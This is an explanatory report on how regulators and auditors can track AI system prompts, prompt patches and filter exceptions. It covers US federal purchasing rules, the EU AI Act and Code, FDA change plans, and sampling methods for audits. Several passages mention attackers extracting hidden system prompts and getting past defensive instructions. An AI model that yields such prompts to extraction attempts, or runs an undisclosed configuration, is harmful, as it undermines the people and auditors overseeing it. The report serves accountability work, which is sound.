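| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly reduces unsafe replies | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones a user defines |
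| Accessibility | Anyone can change behaviour by editing text | Readable text doesn't make behaviour predictable |
| Adaptability | Prompts can set up specialised assistants | Models lose track of rules in long contexts |
| Performance | Good instructions raise accuracy | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow lower-priority instructions more reliably |
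| Security | Defensive instructions block many attacks | Attackers can often extract the prompt |
| Implementation | Repeated revision produces good prompts | Automatically written prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
| Auditability | Documentation makes prompts traceable | Frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which version was active |

The review collects claims without testing them, so some of the contradictions may only reflect different models or tasks. But if a prompt's effect depends on the model and the task, nobody can determine it by reading the prompt.

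Neumann and colleagues also found eight policy documents on system prompts, and they studied the American and European approaches closely. Both use a prompt's wording as a proxy for the model's behaviour, which assumes that prompts control models more reliably than the research supports. The researchers warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company satisfies a rule with a well-written prompt that the model doesn't reliably follow. Some of the other documents go further. A draft testing kit from Singapore proposes measuring how prompts affect data leaks and over-filtering, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans change controls for the prompts in a procurement trial.

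### Federal purchasing in the United States

Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents (Federal Register, 2025).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. Neumann and colleagues note that such summaries usually leave out the system prompt. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts,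 the types of output that filters restrict, and any prompts or classifiers that a reseller has added. If the shop sold its assistant to an agency, its patches would count as reseller additions.

Even the fuller level has gaps. A vendor could accurately list what its filter restricts without mentioning which accounts are exempt. According to a footnote in the memo, agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, but a one-line patch might not count as either. Agencies may also request the results of bias evaluations, but the memo gives no method for testing the effect of a disclosed prompt.

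Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, or before extending them. However, they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### The European code for the largest models

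The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most powerful ones. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that includes its system prompt and states the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse.

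The Code doesn't specify which system prompt a provider must submit, although one model may run with several. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, included an instruction to take a non-partisan viewpoint on some political questions, but its API prompt didn't. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that a provider must submit the prompts of all its own products that use the model. Chan works at the research organisation GovAI, and his brief is an interpretation that hasn't been formally peer reviewed. He thinks the Code is unlikely to cover prompts written by companies that build on the model, so the report would probably not include the shop's refund line.

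Chan also argues that the submitted prompt must match the one in use, because the Code defines a system prompt as text given to the model before the user's interaction begins. He suggests that the AI Office ask providers whether their prompts are current, compare them cautiously with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and request documents on how providers prevent unauthorized changes. These checks could expose a careless provider, but they would be weaker against one that deliberately submitted one prompt and ran another, since none of them captures a live request.

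Neumann and colleagues credit the Code for supplying the prompt to the teams that evaluate the model, which at least lets them examine the text alongside the model's behaviour. But the researchers found no requirement for prompt versions, change logs or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. A report could therefore be out of date a week after a provider submits it.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

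The AI Act's main record-keeping rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. They would probably cover an assistant the shop built to rank job applicants, but probably not its assistant that answers questions about pans.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. It doesn't mention prompts, thresholds, exceptions or configuration fingerprints. There is still a good argument for including a fingerprint, because a provider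 could hardly use its logs to identify a modification if they didn't show which configuration was running.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI share a decision, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. On that view, the hiring assistant's log should also show who could overrule the assistant and whether they did.

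The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer to requiring a register. Article 11 requires the provider to write the documentation before release and keep it up to date, and Annex IV requires it to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, but the public generally can't. The word "relevant" also leaves the provider some choice about which patches to include.

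After release, the provider must monitor the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether corrective or preventive action is needed. Monitoring may therefore lead to more patches, which then belong in the documentation.

An amendment, the Omnibus, postponed most of these duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date.

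| Duties | Apply from | Postponed? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit, including automatic logs | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including automatic logs | 2 August 2028 | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

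For now, a customer of a company that uses AI to rank job applicants can't rely on Article 12 to get logs, and would have to ask for them in a contract.

### When small changes add up

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the original assessment didn't foresee or plan it, and if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* seems to cover more changes, because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. Recitals help to interpret a law but don't create duties themselves.

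The definition covers "a change" but is unclear on whether several changes should be added together. Suppose the hiring assistant was 90% accurate when the shop had it assessed, and each of forty later patches lowers accuracy by half a point. Each patch looks unimportant next to the previous day's version, but together they bring accuracy down to 70%. Comparing the system with the assessed version fits the text better, since the definition refers back to the original assessment and depends on whether the system still complies. But a provider that looks only at one patch at a time could claim in good faith that it has never made a substantial modification.

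Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, which does not include a manager's edit to a prompt. The definition may still allow such edits, because it excludes any change foreseen or planned in the original assessment. A provider could specify that it will reword certain instructions within fixed limits and run named tests each time. A plan that said only "we will edit the prompt as needed" would make the rule meaningless, and an assessor would have little reason to accept it.

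The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has clearer rules for software in medical devices. If a device was cleared through the FDA's usual route, the 510(k), its manufacturer must submit it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017), the FDA tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one it cleared and to consider the cumulative effect of every change since. The manufacturer of a device with forty small losses would therefore have to consider the total loss of 20 points. However, the manufacturer itself judges whether to submit, and if it decides not to, it keeps the reasons in its own files.

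The FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the plan.

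An AI provider could use the same structure for prompt patches, with a limit on the total loss as well as on each change. It would work best for routine edits. Many patches respond to faults that nobody predicted and would still need a separate decision. Medical devices also have a narrower purpose than most assistants, so it is easier to predict what a change to them might affect.

### State and city laws in the United States

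California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a safety framework and report on each new or substantially modified model when they release it. The law doesn't require an independent audit or a list of prompt patches and filter exceptions, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore violate the law by knowingly claiming that a classifier covers all traffic when it doesn't, though an honest mistake probably wouldn't be a violation.

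New York City's Local Law 144 does require employers to have had an independent auditor check an automated hiring tool for bias within the year before they use it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. That comparison could reveal the effect of a bad patch without anyone reading the prompt, but a patch added the day after the audit might go unexamined for almost a year. Neither law covers individual patches or exceptions directly, and neither applies to the shop's refund assistant.

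### What companies publish voluntarily

The public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to release. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. A month earlier, Chan had written that xAI also published prompts, for its API, chat assistant and X bot. According to Chan, Anthropic publishes prompts for its web and phone apps but not for its API, perhaps because the API adds none.

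| Evidence | Can outsiders see the text? | Was it in force? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published prompts | Yes, back to July 2024 | Only the company's word | No evidence |
| xAI's published prompts | Yes, but a line it blamed in July 2025 was missing | Doubtful, after that omission | No evidence |
| Open-source coding agents | Yes, with the code that assembles the prompt | Users can capture requests from their own copy | Users can test it |
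| Prompts extracted from a model | Perhaps | Uncertain | No evidence |
| Company risk reports | Rarely | Only the company's word | The company's summary of its tests |

Willison turned Anthropic's archive of prompts into a series of files so that readers could compare versions. He gave the commits made-up dates to match the releases, and says so openly. Anyone can set the date of a Git commit, so a commit history doesn't prove to auditors when a prompt went live.

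Open-source agents provide the best public evidence. The code for OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe is public, so Willison could point to the files containing their prompts. A user can run the program, intercept its requests and measure what happens when they remove a line. That evidence applies only to the user's own copy, because a company offering the same agent as a service may have changed it.

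Extracted prompts are less reliable. In July 2025, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt. He then added that the refusal might be a display fault, and later that the text users saw might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He had better evidence for ChatGPT's study mode, where several ways of asking for the prompt produced the same text. Such agreement suggests that the text is in the model's prompt, but it may apply only to some users or for a short time.

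Risk reports can cover safeguards that never appear in a prompt. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. It redacted one appendix of its February 2026 report. Readers could not have learned about the unfiltered contractor traffic from that report, because Anthropic had overlooked it.

### How much to keep secret

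Companies hide prompts to protect commercial secrets and safety rules, and to make manipulation and extraction harder, according to Neumann and colleagues. The studies they reviewed report high success rates for extracting prompts, which weakens the last reason. If determined attackers can get the text anyway, secrecy mainly keeps it from customers and researchers. Anthropic has published its chat prompts for two years, so a company can disclose prompts and still run a large service.

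Secrecy is easier to justify for filters and exceptions. The knife patch's register entry would help an attacker, and thieves could use a public list of exempt accounts to choose whose passwords to steal. The shop can instead publish totals, such as the number of exemptions and the coverage of each filter, and show the details to an auditor in confidence. The Code already takes this approach to prompts, which providers send to the AI Office and evaluators. OMB similarly tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

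A company can also commit publicly to a prompt without revealing it. On the day the prompt goes live, the company publishes a hash computed from the prompt and a random key. An auditor who later receives both can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the prompt since. The company could still have published the hash of a prompt it never used, so the auditor also has to check that live requests use that prompt.

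When an audit is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor, whom the company usually pays. Publishing the audit's scope, its methods and who chose the samples would make the auditor easier to trust.

### What an auditor should request

The auditor should choose the dates and samples, and either export the records directly from the systems that hold them or watch someone do it. Otherwise the company could unintentionally send only its best records.

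| Evidence to request | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The register as it stood on three past dates | Backups that the shop's engineers can't edit |
| Complete requests from every product, captured during the audit | The exact text in the register |
| Filter settings and lists of exempt accounts | The approved exceptions |
| The provider's bills and a list of all access keys | The number of decisions each filter logged |
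| Approvals, including those for emergency changes | The dates on which the configuration fingerprint changed |
| Full test results, including failed and abandoned tests | The effects claimed for each patch |
| The provider's approvals for relaxed safeguards | The products and accounts that use them |

For one sample, the auditor should pick 60 of the assistant's replies at random from the provider's records, ask for the full configuration behind each, and check that every patch and exception in it is in the register. If 5% or more of all replies depended on an unregistered patch or exception, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be at most 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). The sample could still miss a patch that applies only to Polish customers, so each product and language needs its own sample.

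The auditor should also sample 20 complaints that staff marked as fixed and ask what they changed. If staff say they added a line to the prompt, the register should contain that line, even if the shop has since deleted it.

The auditor can also estimate how many patches are missing from the register. Suppose the register lists 40 patches. Without consulting it, the auditor searches the live configuration and old tickets and finds 30 patches, of which 24, or 80%, are in the register. If the register contains the same share of all patches, the total is about 40 / 0.8 = 50. Ten would then be unregistered, including four that the auditor hasn't found either. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With only 30 patches in the auditor's sample, the true total could easily be 60. The estimate will also be too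 low if some patches are hard for everyone to find, such as a setting that someone changed in a console without opening a ticket.

To check exceptions, the auditor searches the filter logs for messages that passed despite scoring above the threshold, and for replies with no filter decision. Each should match an approved exception that was in force at the time. The auditor can also pick several expired exceptions and, with each account owner's consent, send a harmless test message from the account to confirm that the filter is working again.

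All these checks are valid only if the assistant the auditor examines is the one customers use. To test this, the auditor asks the same refund questions through ordinary customer accounts that the shop can't link to the audit. Suppose the audit copy promises a refund in 2 of 100 conversations and the live assistant does so in 12 of 100. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the auditor requests the log entries for the live conversations. They may show a different prompt, a backup model or an experiment the auditor wasn't told about. If the recorded configurations match the audit copy's, either the logs are incomplete or the difference comes from the provider's layer, which the shop can't see.
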